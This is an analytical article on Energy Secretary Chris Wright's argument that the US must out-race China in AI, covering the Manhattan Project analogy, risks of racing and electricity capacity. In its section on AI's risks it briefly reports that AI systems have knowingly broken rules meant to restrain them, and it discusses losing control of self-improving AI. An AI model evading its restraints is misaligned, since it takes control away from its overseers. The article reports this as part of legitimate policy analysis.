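# Chris Wright's claim that America must win an AI race with China

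## Who Chris Wright is and what he has said about the race

Chris Wright, the United States Secretary of Energy, argues that his country is in a race for leadership in artificial intelligence (AI), that China must not win it, and that the supply of electricity will decide the outcome. He has spoken of this race since his first weeks in office in February 2025, at weapons laboratories, on social media and to foreign policy audiences. The phrase "AI race" refers to the idea that the United States and China are competing for a lead in AI that one of them will win. Wright usually does not say what would count as winning, and his wording changes from one occasion to the next.

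Wright came to the job from the oil and gas business. He studied mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he worked on nuclear fusion, and then worked on solar energy as a graduate student at Berkeley. In 1992 he founded Pinnacle Technologies, which mapped the cracks that drillers open in rock by pumping fluid into it at high pressure. Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'* credits Pinnacle with helping to launch commercial shale gas production in the late 1990s. He ran the company until 2006, chaired Stroud Energy, an early shale gas producer, and later founded and led Liberty Energy, a fracking and oilfield services firm. He also sat on the board of Oklo, a nuclear start-up, and led Liberty's investment in the geothermal company Fervo Energy, as Heatmap News' *Transcript* (2026) notes. At his confirmation hearing,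 reproduced in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Wright Nomination* (2025), he promised to cut his ties across the energy industry. The Senate confirmed him on 3 February 2025.

An energy secretary has a say in AI partly because the data centres where companies train and run AI models need electricity. A very large one can need a gigawatt (GW), about what one large nuclear reactor produces. Private companies build most data centres and power plants, but the Department of Energy (DOE) can lend to power projects and offer federal land to reactor developers. Wright recommended both tools to senators in May 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act also lets the secretary issue an emergency order to keep a power plant running. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With U.S. Secretary of Energy Chris Wright* (2025),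 he said he was using emergency powers to prevent the closure of coal plants. He wants more firm capacity, meaning plants such as gas, coal and nuclear that can run whenever the grid needs them, unlike wind and solar without storage. He judges a power source by what it delivers at peak demand, when the grid must supply the most electricity. He calls his wider goal energy abundance, which means producing much more energy at lower cost rather than limiting its use.

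DOE also owns 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne, and they run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* describes one of them, Frontier, as the first machine to pass a quintillion (a billion billion) calculations per second, in 2022. In his opening statement to senators in June 2025, Wright said that DOE had four of the world's top ten computers (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *The President's Budget Request for the U.S. Department of Energy*, 2026). On the day Wright visited Oak Ridge, more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories were testing leading AI models on research problems in an event with OpenAI and Anthropic. Since November 2025 DOE has also led the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to scientific research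 that President Trump launched by executive order, according to Physics Today.

Wright's job as energy secretary also includes nuclear weapons. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, told the confirmation hearing that roughly half of DOE's budget goes to nuclear security and to cleaning up waste from Cold War weapons production. The energy secretary is therefore partly a defence official, which may help explain why Wright so readily makes wartime comparisons.

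### The record

Transcripts exist for Wright's longest appearances, which include the two Senate hearings, the Council on Foreign Relations event, and his conversation at the Atlantic Council's energy forum in June 2026. Golden (2026) published the full Atlantic Council transcript in *US Energy Secretary Chris Wright*. The Department of Energy published his statements from the laboratory visits in *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025) and *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025).

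The rest of his statements come from press reports. The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* quotes his July 2025 post on X. The wording of the May 2025 video comes from Daily Kos' *Energy secretary ominously brags that AI is Manhattan Project 2*, a hostile article on a partisan site, though it quotes him directly. Chow's TIME article, *Why Trump's Energy Secretary Wants Data Centers to Cover the U.S.*, contains edited excerpts of an interview with him, and Fox News repeated the line about AI as the administration's top scientific priority. FedScoop's *Energy secretary sees 'growing' opposition to AI as 'very real' risk* quotes him at a budget hearing in the first half of 2026.

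| Date | Occasion | Wright's words | Does he name China? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Senate confirmation hearing | "we want to lead the world in that industry" | Not on AI | Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources |
| 24 February 2025 | Remarks to the press, Los Alamos | "it's critical that we win this race as well" | No | Laskey |
| 25 February 2025 | Statement after visiting Los Alamos and Sandia | "win the next race: AI"; "great power competition" | No | Department of Energy |
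| 28 February 2025 | Statement at Oak Ridge | "the United States will win the global AI race" | No | Department of Energy |
| May 2025 | Senate appropriations hearing | "power global AI leadership" | Only on nuclear reactors | American Nuclear Society |
| May 2025 | Video on X | "We have to lead and win the AI race" | Not in the words quoted | Daily Kos |
| 18 June 2025 | Senate energy committee, opening statement | "the next Manhattan Project is clearly AI" | No | Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources |
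| July 2025 | Post on X | "The AI race is the second Manhattan project" | No | The Hill |
| 5 September 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | "stay ahead of China in AI"; "We need to lead in AI" | Yes | Council on Foreign Relations |
| November 2025, published in December | TIME interview | "the No. 1 scientific priority of the Trump administration" | Not in the excerpts | Chow |
| First half of 2026 | Budget hearing in Congress | "going very negative on AI, and this is a risk" | Not in the words quoted | FedScoop |
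| 9 June 2026 | Atlantic Council forum | "the United States, not China, leads in AI" | Yes | Golden |

### What stays the same and what changes

Wright did not speak of an AI race at his confirmation hearing, though the elements of his later argument all came up separately. Senators raised AI more often than he did, mostly as a source of new demand for power. His main remark on it came when Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania asked him to support a summit on energy and AI in that state. Wright replied that the country wanted to build a new American industry in AI and lead the world in it. "For our economic and national security, we'd better," he said, adding that no new industry can grow without the energy to support it. China came up in discussions of the manufacturing that went there after it joined the World Trade Organization, American imports of enriched uranium, and the access of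 Chinese and Russian citizens to the national laboratories.

Three weeks into the job, Wright stood outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's former house in Los Alamos and told reporters that it would be "equally harrowing if we end up second and behind in AI", as Laskey reports. He called AI the next Manhattan Project, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The setting may have suggested the comparison, but he repeated it at Oak Ridge, in both items on X, in two Senate hearings and at the Council on Foreign Relations. By June 2025 Heinrich was quoting it back to him while objecting to proposed cuts in research. Wright did not use it in his Atlantic Council conversation a year later, although one appearance is weak evidence that he has dropped it.

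Wright puts energy first in nearly every version of the claim. At Oak Ridge he said the United States would win, "but first, we must unleash our energy dominance", using the administration's phrase for producing more energy at home and exporting the surplus. In September 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that only a failure to build generating capacity could keep the country from leading in AI. In June 2026 he described his task as helping the electricity system catch up, "so we don't slow the progress of AI". Starting with his exchange with McCormick, he has also repeatedly given national security and the economy together as the reasons the race matters.

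He is less consistent about which part of his department has to win the race. At Los Alamos he said the laboratories had to "work at high speed" to win. At the Council on Foreign Relations he talked about power plants and permits. FedScoop's undated report *Energy secretary* covers both laboratory computing and more nuclear and coal power for data centres, under the heading that government should "get out of the way".

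Wright said "win" in February and May 2025 and has usually said "lead" since. I would not read much softening into this change, because the occasions differ as well. He said "win" on laboratory visits and in a short video, and "lead" more often in testimony and long conversations. He had also said "lead" in January 2025, before he spoke of winning, and in May he used both verbs in one sentence.

The difference between winning and leading still matters for testing the claim, because a race ends when somebody wins it, while a lead can grow, shrink or change hands. Wright comes nearest to saying how big a lead is enough in an undated video that Gigafact's *Chris Wright* transcribes, where he wants the country to be "the leader in AI and the leader by a fair margin". He doesn't specify how large that margin should be, or whether he means a lead in the best models, the most computing power or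 the widest use.

He does not always name the rival either. In the February 2025 statements he refers to a "global AI race" and a "great power competition", though a listener could guess which country he meant. In May, Senator Katie Britt of Alabama told him that China had at least 28 reactors under construction, about half of the world's total, and that the United States faced an AI race and an energy race and "must win both". Wright agreed with her about the reactors and blamed American regulation for the gap, but in the American Nuclear Society's account he did not respond to her point about AI. Competition between the two countries was among the topics when he recorded an episode of the podcast Memos to the President at a technology fair, probably in June 2025, but the episode notes do not quote him.

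The first dated quotation in which Wright sets China against the United States in AI is from September 2025, and the plainest is from June 2026. He does not use "win" and "China" together in any of the quotations in the table. That America must win an AI race with China is a fair summary of his position, but he has mostly spoken about winning and about China separately.

In 2026 Wright began to present part of the American public as a second opponent, alongside China. He told lawmakers that the growing hostility to AI was a risk and that stopping its development would be "a loss to America". At the Atlantic Council on 9 June he blamed a "professional scare people class" that he said had some overseas money behind it. He said the movement to frighten people about AI and data centres was "in the lead right now" but would lose. Three weeks later, at a summit held by Amazon's cloud business,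 he sounded more conciliatory. *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics* (Combs, 2026) reports that he said there was "nothing wrong" with the critics and that he aimed to win "hearts and minds". But he still called the worries about power, water and jobs exaggerated and urged the industry to answer them, according to TechNews' *美能源部長挺 AI 資料中心* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same speech.

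Wright was already discussing AI's costs and public benefits in 2025, so his remarks about them in 2026 do not mark a shift away from winning the race. In September 2025 he told Axios (*Data centers should be ready to bring their own power, Wright says*, 2025) that data centre developers should provide their own electricity where the grid has too little. In the TIME interview two months later, he said that hyperscalers, the companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that build very large data centres, must bring more new capacity than they use and pay rates that help to "stop the price rises". He also granted that some public opposition has good reasons behind it. In September 2025 he expected AI to help people without strong quantitative skills to catch up, and in November he hoped it would turn many fatal cancers into manageable conditions. He returned to the benefits at the Atlantic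 Council, saying they will be "massively larger than the downsides" moments after saying that the United States must lead and China must not. He gives more attention to public hostility in 2026, but he still talks about the race.

His September 2026 interviews fit this pattern where they are relevant to it. The one with Heatmap News at New York Climate Week took its headline from his views on wind power. In the other, with the Daily Caller on 17 September, he argued that AI and data centre companies should have to help build new power infrastructure, and noted that some had agreed to pay above-market prices for electricity. This account comes from *Secretary Wright Joins Daily Caller Fireside Chat* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum user's summary of DOE's video. The summary is good enough to show that he repeated the demand he had made to Axios a year earlier, but because it is a paraphrase, we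 can't tell from it whether he talked about winning, leading, or China that day.

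## Why Wright says second place would be dangerous

Wright gave his fullest explanation in September 2025, when the energy historian Daniel Yergin asked him how AI would strain the power grid. It takes up about a hundred words of the Council on Foreign Relations transcript. Wright began with the Second World War, when the United States developed an atomic bomb and Germany also had a bomb programme. He asked the audience to imagine today's world if Germany had got there first: "I don't know what it is, but it's not this world." He said AI will also have "massive" consequences for defence and national security. If China got "meaningfully ahead", he argued, the United States would become "the secondary nation of the planet", and Americans would not want to live in that world either, so the country has to lead.

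He did not name any military use of AI or describe what a secondary nation would lose. He had said a little more at Oak Ridge in February 2025, in his first month in office and six months before the Council event. There he described the Manhattan Project as an urgent race against Nazi Germany, according to the Tennessee business site Teknovation.biz. He also said that China was "massively focused on artificial intelligence" and that without bold moves "we will lose Manhattan Project 2", the radio station WUOT (2025) reported.

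In Albuquerque three days before the Oak Ridge visit, Wright drew a different lesson from the same history, praising the Manhattan Project for ending the war early and saving American lives (Grover, 2025). In that version the bomb was valuable because America had it and used it, whereas at Oak Ridge it was valuable because it kept Germany from having it first. An official in Beijing would probably find the Albuquerque version more alarming.

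Wright's step from "AI matters for defence" to "second place is dangerous" depends on three unstated assumptions: that a lead in AI would be decisive, that it would last long enough to be used, and that hurrying to get it does not create a worse danger than losing it. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts a similar list with "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined for a lead big enough to make complete world domination possible.

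Wright does not make clear how dangerous second place would be. A "secondary nation" could be like Britain after 1945, rich and secure but no longer first, but the comparison with a Nazi bomb suggests conquest. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* draws a similar distinction between winning militarily and winning economically, which it treats as closer to securing oil than to building nuclear weapons. The milder reading requires much less evidence, but it also gives Wright much less reason to invoke the Manhattan Project.

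### How well the Manhattan Project fits

The Manhattan Project comparison works best as a statement about urgency and scale. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang put the project's cost at 0.4% of American GDP and write that powerful corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects".

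The comparison is weaker when it comes to the rival. The United States and Germany were at war, while the United States and China are competitors that trade with each other. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* says the answer depends on whether the two countries are in an existential struggle. Germany was also never close to a bomb. Allied investigators had largely established this by the end of 1944, and Germany surrendered two months before the first American test. Fear of coming second was reasonable given what people knew in 1942, but they overestimated Germany, and the American project continued after the reason for it had gone.

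The wartime programme was secret and government-run, and it made one product for one customer. Private firms build today's leading AI models and sell them around the world, which makes the technology hard to keep from a rival. At the Council, Wright himself counted companies and private capital among America's strengths. Even his own laboratories buy commercial technology. Argonne's Equinox supercomputer will use 10,000 chips, which the NVIDIA executive Ian Buck described in the company's *Powering the Next American Century* as the same ones that companies use to train AI.

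The race to build the bomb also had a clear end, the test of July 1945, which showed that the bomb worked. AI has no comparable moment. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), two American law professors point out that the White House compares AI to the space race, which ended with a flag on the Moon, while competition in AI just continues. Wright partly concedes this when he says "meaningfully ahead".

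After America won, its monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. Even during the monopoly, the Soviet Union defied America by blockading Berlin for almost a year. An arms race followed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps describes 1945 to 1962 as a period of deep uncertainty and repeated crises. Hendrycks and colleagues add that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Wright could fairly answer that all this was still better than Hitler getting the bomb first. But the history supports him only on that point, and it gives little support to the idea that a lead ends a rivalry.

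Wright also leaves out that some of the wartime scientists feared the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and how they handled that risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton set it at three in a million. The test went ahead because calculations put the danger below that figure. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than one in ten.

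### What a lead could be worth

A lead may still be valuable, and Wright could make a stronger case than he has. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "subnuclear" weapons that would let one state overpower others while leaving their nuclear arsenals intact. Their examples include new kinds of drone and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure.

Cyberattack is probably the best example for Wright's argument. Better AI finds more flaws in software, and the country that has it can search both its own systems and its rival's. Power grids and similar networks often run old software that operators cannot easily switch off to repair, so known flaws stay open for years. The defender has to close all of them, because an attacker needs only one. Even a lead of a few months could therefore matter if it coincided with a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues also see an economic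 route to dominance, because if AI agents did the work of skilled staff, adding chips would be something like adding people.

They go further and suggest that AI might locate an enemy's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers or make missile defence work, which would be decisive in Bostrom's sense. The political scientist James Fearon thinks this is very unlikely. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that nobody could test a first strike of this kind in advance, and that the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep systems off any network. If Fearon is right, a China that was far ahead in AI still could not safely attack a nuclear-armed United States. The United States would then be a "secondary nation" only in the milder sense, though the worry about infrastructure and conventional war would still be serious.

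Arbel and Tokson think that AI knowledge leaks too fast for anyone to stay far ahead. Their main example is o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that did better on hard problems by working through them at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival's answers. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese firms obtained through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge, which are harder to copy.

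This objection also applies to a Chinese lead. If America cannot keep a lead for long, China presumably can't either, so a country can recover from second place. Wright would have to explain why a Chinese lead would last.

One possible explanation is that AI could improve itself. A system that did AI research could build a better successor, which could do the same, and a lead of a few months might grow too large to close. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages are arguably already visible in how much engineering AI coding agents do. But the same process that could make a lead decisive would also make rushing most dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues, who take the strategic advantage of winning seriously,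 say that people who started such a process at full speed would very likely lose control of it.

### Whether China wants the same prize

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh questions whether China is trying to win such a race. In a 2025 paper, quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant ways still is one. He finds the strong version of the story almost only in the West. He says the real race is between mostly American companies trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Writing with Kristy Loke in The Wire China, he adds that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that its leaders have not made it a national target. The historian Niall Ferguson disagrees.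 In a working paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), he describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on getting AI into industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone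 had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Public documents can't rule out a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not obviously act "in public" as if it were racing to superintelligence. According to the same Transformer article, China set itself the goal in 2017 of being a world leader in AI by 2030, so it is certainly competing for something. Wright did not mention AGI at the Council, and a country could get meaningfully ahead without trying to build a superintelligence if it put good AI into its factories, drones and hacking units faster than anyone else. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence therefore counts heavily against the view that China is sprinting towards AGI, but less heavily against Wright's claim.

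Ó hÉigeartaigh also complains that many of the people who promote the race gain from the investment and light regulation it helps to justify. OpenAI's Sam Altman used Wright's favourite comparison in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames the arms race framing for the sacrifice of domestic regulation, and quotes politicians of both parties, including President Biden, who used similar language. A claim can suit lobbyists and still be true, so this is more a reason to ask for evidence than to dismiss Wright.

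### Whether racing adds to the danger

Wright describes falling behind as the danger, but his critics think the effort to stay ahead could be worse. Rendall and colleagues list three ways a race could go wrong: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of the AI they build. Competitors who prize being first have less time for safety research, more reason to keep secrets and less chance of working together on safety. Former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage writes in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that companies are already cutting corners on safety.

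A state that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, even if it was wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage long before open war, beginning with spies and tampering by insiders and rising to attacks on data centres' cooling systems or nearby power plants. Some of the plants that Wright wants to build would then be targets. The risk of sabotage is why they oppose a government Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a commission that advises Congress recommended in 2024. They argue that China could see such a site from space and would not wait for it to succeed. The objection applies to that proposal more than to Wright, who uses the phrase "Manhattan Project" mainly to call for power plants and faster construction. Only weeks before the paper came out, Hendrycks's co-author Wang had paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President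 Trump that America must win the AI war.

Several writers think a crisis could start in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a cycle in which American technology controls and Chinese responses provoke each other until a cornered China looks for leverage in Taiwan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames this risk on treating the contest as winner-takes-all. Arbel and Tokson argue more generally that each country treats the other's spending as proof that the race is real.

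Racing also has serious defenders. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states can only guess what their rivals have, so she would rather get through it quickly. She also hopes AGI will help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. But she assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests and the size of computing sites, and she concedes that China might prefer secrecy. The Manhattan Project, which Wright takes as his model, was extremely secret. Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and on that timetable the uncertain period would be short even if no one sped up.

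The other main defence comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also used to work at OpenAI. In 2024 he argued that a healthy lead gives the leader time to work on safety when it matters most. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not attack before America won the race, and that Washington would use its lead in this way. Doing so would mean giving up part of the lead, and events in September 2026 give some reason to doubt that Washington would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him, according to Yildirim's *Politicians to Humanity* (2026). But days earlier President Trump had dismissed warnings of human extinction, saying his priority was to stay ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*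 (2026).

Slowing down alone also has problems. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped. They want the United States to stay competitive in chips and drones without seeking total dominance. Arbel and Tokson also think an American lead is worth having. Both positions are compatible with Wright's wish to lead, but neither fits well with his suggestion that second place would resemble a world in which the Nazis had the bomb.

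### What Wright says about AI's own risks

Wright mostly describes AI as a tool that makes people more capable. At the 2026 AI+ Expo of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank Schmidt founded, he said AI "doesn't love, it doesn't have passion". According to NVIDIA's account, he called it "a thing that supercharges humans" and said it "does not replace you". At the Council he contrasted AI with earlier computing, which in his view had helped the most able people and left others behind.

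Wright was talking about jobs and human purpose at the Expo, and his remarks are reasonable, if optimistic, reassurance about those. They do not answer the worry about control. Rendall and colleagues say it is a common misconception that an AI must be conscious to be a threat. A system only has to pursue the wrong goal competently, and they cite recent cases in which AI systems knowingly broke rules meant to restrain them. Wright's optimism is also hard to reconcile with his warning about China. The economic argument for a decisive lead depends on AI doing work in place of people. If AI only makes people better at their jobs, a country that is somewhat behind has less to fear.

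Wright discusses the dangers of a Chinese lead, too little electricity and a hostile public. The Council on Foreign Relations transcript contains nothing about AI safety, loss of control or agreements with China. A brief news search found no statement by him on these subjects, but he gives many interviews and may have addressed them elsewhere.

His history may explain some of this. He told the Council that a professor visited his high school in the early 1980s and predicted that industrial civilisation would collapse around the year 2000 as oil, gas and coal ran out. That prediction led Wright to study fusion. The collapse never came, and he now calls the story "very familiar" when he talks about climate change. The experience might well have made him slow to believe later predictions of disaster, though he has not connected it to AI himself.

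Another cabinet member, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, said in October 2026 that the United States would propose a system with China for warning of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

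## Why Wright says electricity will decide the race

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Wright said America already has the companies, technology, scientists and capital to lead in AI, and called a failure to build generating capacity "the only thing" that could stop it. The reasoning is that more power plants allow more data centres and chips, and the extra computing produces better AI.

Wright's reasoning is sound but incomplete. Companies improve their models partly by training them with more computing power, and they need still more to serve customers. A 1 GW data center can run several hundred thousand high-end chips. But electricity only helps a country that can get the chips, and better chips or training methods can improve AI without any new power plants.

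### The 178 GW

Wright told the Council that he had inherited plans to close 100 GW of power plants, mostly coal and gas, within five years and to build 22 GW, a net loss of 78 GW. He said the country instead needs to gain at least 100 GW of firm capacity to stay ahead of China in AI. The difference is at least 178 GW, or about 36 GW a year.

Wright's figures closely match those in the Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025), published two months before he spoke. The report warns that without enough data centres to win "the AI arms race", adversaries could control digital infrastructure. It also includes factors that his calculation omits.

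| Planned change by 2030 | GW | In Wright's sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Closures, mostly coal (71) and gas (25) | −104 | Yes |
| New firm plants, mostly gas (20) | +22 | Yes |
| New solar | +124 | No |
| New wind | +32 | No |
| New four-hour batteries | +31 | No |
| Net change | +105 | |

Wright said he was counting plants that can run "24/7", and 22 GW is correct for those plants. But he described the net loss as "the plan that's in our system right now", and his audience would not have learned that he had left out almost nine-tenths of the planned construction. The net gain of 105 GW is misleading too, because it includes solar capacity, which produces nothing at night.

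DOE's analysts avoided this problem by simulating the grid hour by hour through 12 years of weather. The hours in which some region ran short of power would rise from about 8 a year to 818 if every planned closure went ahead, and to 270 if no plants closed. The department based its warning of a hundredfold increase in outages on the 818 figure. The analysts note that grid operators would not let these shortages happen. They interpret the shortfall as data centres that could not connect, which supports Wright's point about AI better than it supports warnings of blackouts.

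The analysts also calculated that if no plants closed, the grid would need another 23 GW of "perfect capacity", meaning imaginary plants that never break down. Wright's target implies that even with every old plant kept open and the planned 22 GW built, the country would need another 78 GW of firm capacity, more than three times the 23 GW in his department's model.

Real plants break down, which accounts for some of the difference, and higher demand could account for most of the rest. DOE assumed that data centres would need another 50 GW by 2030, but the forecasts it considered ranged from 35 to 108 GW. At the top of that range, the extra 58 GW would raise the gap to roughly 80 GW, close to Wright's figure. His target is therefore reasonable if the AI boom is very large, but generous if it is the size his department assumed.

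Even 50 GW is not a low estimate. *The Race to Power AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, cites an International Energy Agency forecast that the world's data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That increase averages about 53 GW worldwide, nearly 80% of it in the United States and China. The comparison is rough because DOE's figure starts a year earlier and measures capacity rather than average use.

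DOE also counted closures that owners had announced but not formally begun, yet it counted new projects only if they were finished, under construction or backed by signed agreements. Some caution was sensible because many proposed projects fail, but DOE has already proved too cautious about batteries. Companies added 18.2 GW of them in the year to September 2026 and plan another 24.3 GW by September 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026), which uses data from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency inside Wright's own department. Together, those additions would exceed the 31 GW that DOE allowed for the whole period to 2030.

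*Statement on DOE Resource Adequacy Report* (2025), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, noted "important differences in data and assumptions" but agreed with DOE that the need for adequate generation was urgent. Advanced Energy United and two other clean energy trade groups asked DOE to reconsider, arguing that it had overlooked viable ways to keep the grid reliable, according to United's *DOE's Resource Adequacy Report*. NERC's view should carry more weight because the trade groups represent companies that sell the technologies Wright leaves out. But NERC endorsed the general warning, and Wright's 100 GW target goes well beyond that.

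### What he has done about it

Stopping plants from closing is the quickest way to improve Wright's total. In *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026), the Department of Energy credits the administration with keeping more than 17 GW of coal capacity from going offline in 2025. That is about a tenth of the 178 GW, although it may include plants whose owners changed their plans as demand rose.

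Wright's emergency orders have sometimes kept useful plants available. Stanton Unit 1, a coal unit in Orlando, generated 66,230 megawatt-hours in the seven days from 31 January 2026, during and after Winter Storm Fern, an average of almost 400 megawatts. On 30 November Wright ordered the utility to keep the unit available through this winter as well.

His case is much weaker at J.H. Campbell, a 64-year-old coal plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years arranging replacements, and state regulators and the regional grid operator had agreed that these would more than make up for the lost output. Shortly before the plant was due to close in 2025, DOE ordered it to stay open. Three D.C. Circuit judges ruled on 11 September 2026 that the circumstances did not justify the order (*People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*). They read section 202(c)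 as covering a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by DOE in particular, and they left long-term planning to the states. They added that DOE's reading of "emergency" would invite frequent federal interventions and threaten the stability of the energy market (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

Wright issued a seventh order for Campbell two months later, while DOE asked the full court to rehear the case. The owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton 2026, *DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*). The Sierra Club, one of the groups that sued, says the administration's orders in six states have cost more than $600 million (Daly 2026, *Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay open past retirement*). If the ruling stands, Wright will find it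 hard to use emergency orders against the kind of shortage he describes, which builds up over five years.

For new plants, Wright relies mostly on gas and faster permits. Former officials from the Trump, Biden and Obama administrations share his concern about permits. Political Wire's *U.S. Risks Losing Tech Race Without Energy Push* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they warned in October 2026 that the country could lose a technological and industrial race with China unless Congress passed a broad energy-permitting bill. The report also cites long delays in building transmission lines. Wright's calculation includes only power plants, but a new plant is of little use to a distant data centre without a line connecting them.

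Wright's approach has made the most progress on gas. *US pulls ahead of China in building natural gas* (Patteson, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the United States had moved ahead of China in building gas power for AI data centres. The Environmental Defense Fund, another of the groups that sued over Campbell, also finds that plans for fossil fuel plants are recovering. Its report *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) shows that developers cancelled only 1.5 GW of the 51.6 GW of fossil capacity planned at the start of 2025. But a shortage of gas turbines could delay new plants. Even if no old plant closed, Wright would need about 100 GW of new firm capacity in five years, roughly twice the fossil capacity planned at the start of 2025.

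Nuclear power will come too late to help much. In September 2025 Wright predicted that several small reactors would be "critical", meaning "running and producing heat", at Idaho National Laboratory in 2026. President Trump had set a goal of three critical reactors by 4 July. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) reports that developers met that goal with days to spare. A fourth reactor, Aalo-X in Idaho, followed on 4 July, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

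Wright was right about the number and the date, but at least one reactor, Aalo-X, achieved only "zero-power" criticality, meaning that it sustained a chain reaction while producing almost no heat. This shows that the reactor physics works, but the developer still has to show that the reactor can run at full power for long periods. Wright told the Council that small reactors were five or six years from supplying the grid. The administration also plans $17.5 billion in loans for ten large reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline*), but reactors of that size usually take many years to build.

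### Wind, solar and batteries

Wright leaves wind and solar out of his sum because he thinks they supply too little power when demand peaks. His example is Inauguration Day in January 2025, when it was very cold across PJM, the grid region that serves about 65 million people in and around the mid-Atlantic states. He told the Council that wind, solar and batteries supplied less than 3% of the power at the peak, while coal, gas and nuclear supplied more than 80% and even oil supplied 4%. If wind and solar are missing at the peak, he argued, "they don't really provide any value to the grid". He also argued that extra electricity doesn't always help, because supply has to match demand at every moment, and wind power on a night when demand is low only makes other plants cut their output.

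Winter peaks are a problem. In DOE's model, shortfalls persisted even when no plants closed, particularly in winter. But PJM's highest demand normally comes on hot summer afternoons, when solar panels are working, and PJM has fewer batteries than Texas or California. A source that produces no power at one peak can still save fuel during the rest of the year, and a data centre uses power at all hours. Wright's own department also urged planners to look beyond peak hours when judging whether a grid has enough supply.

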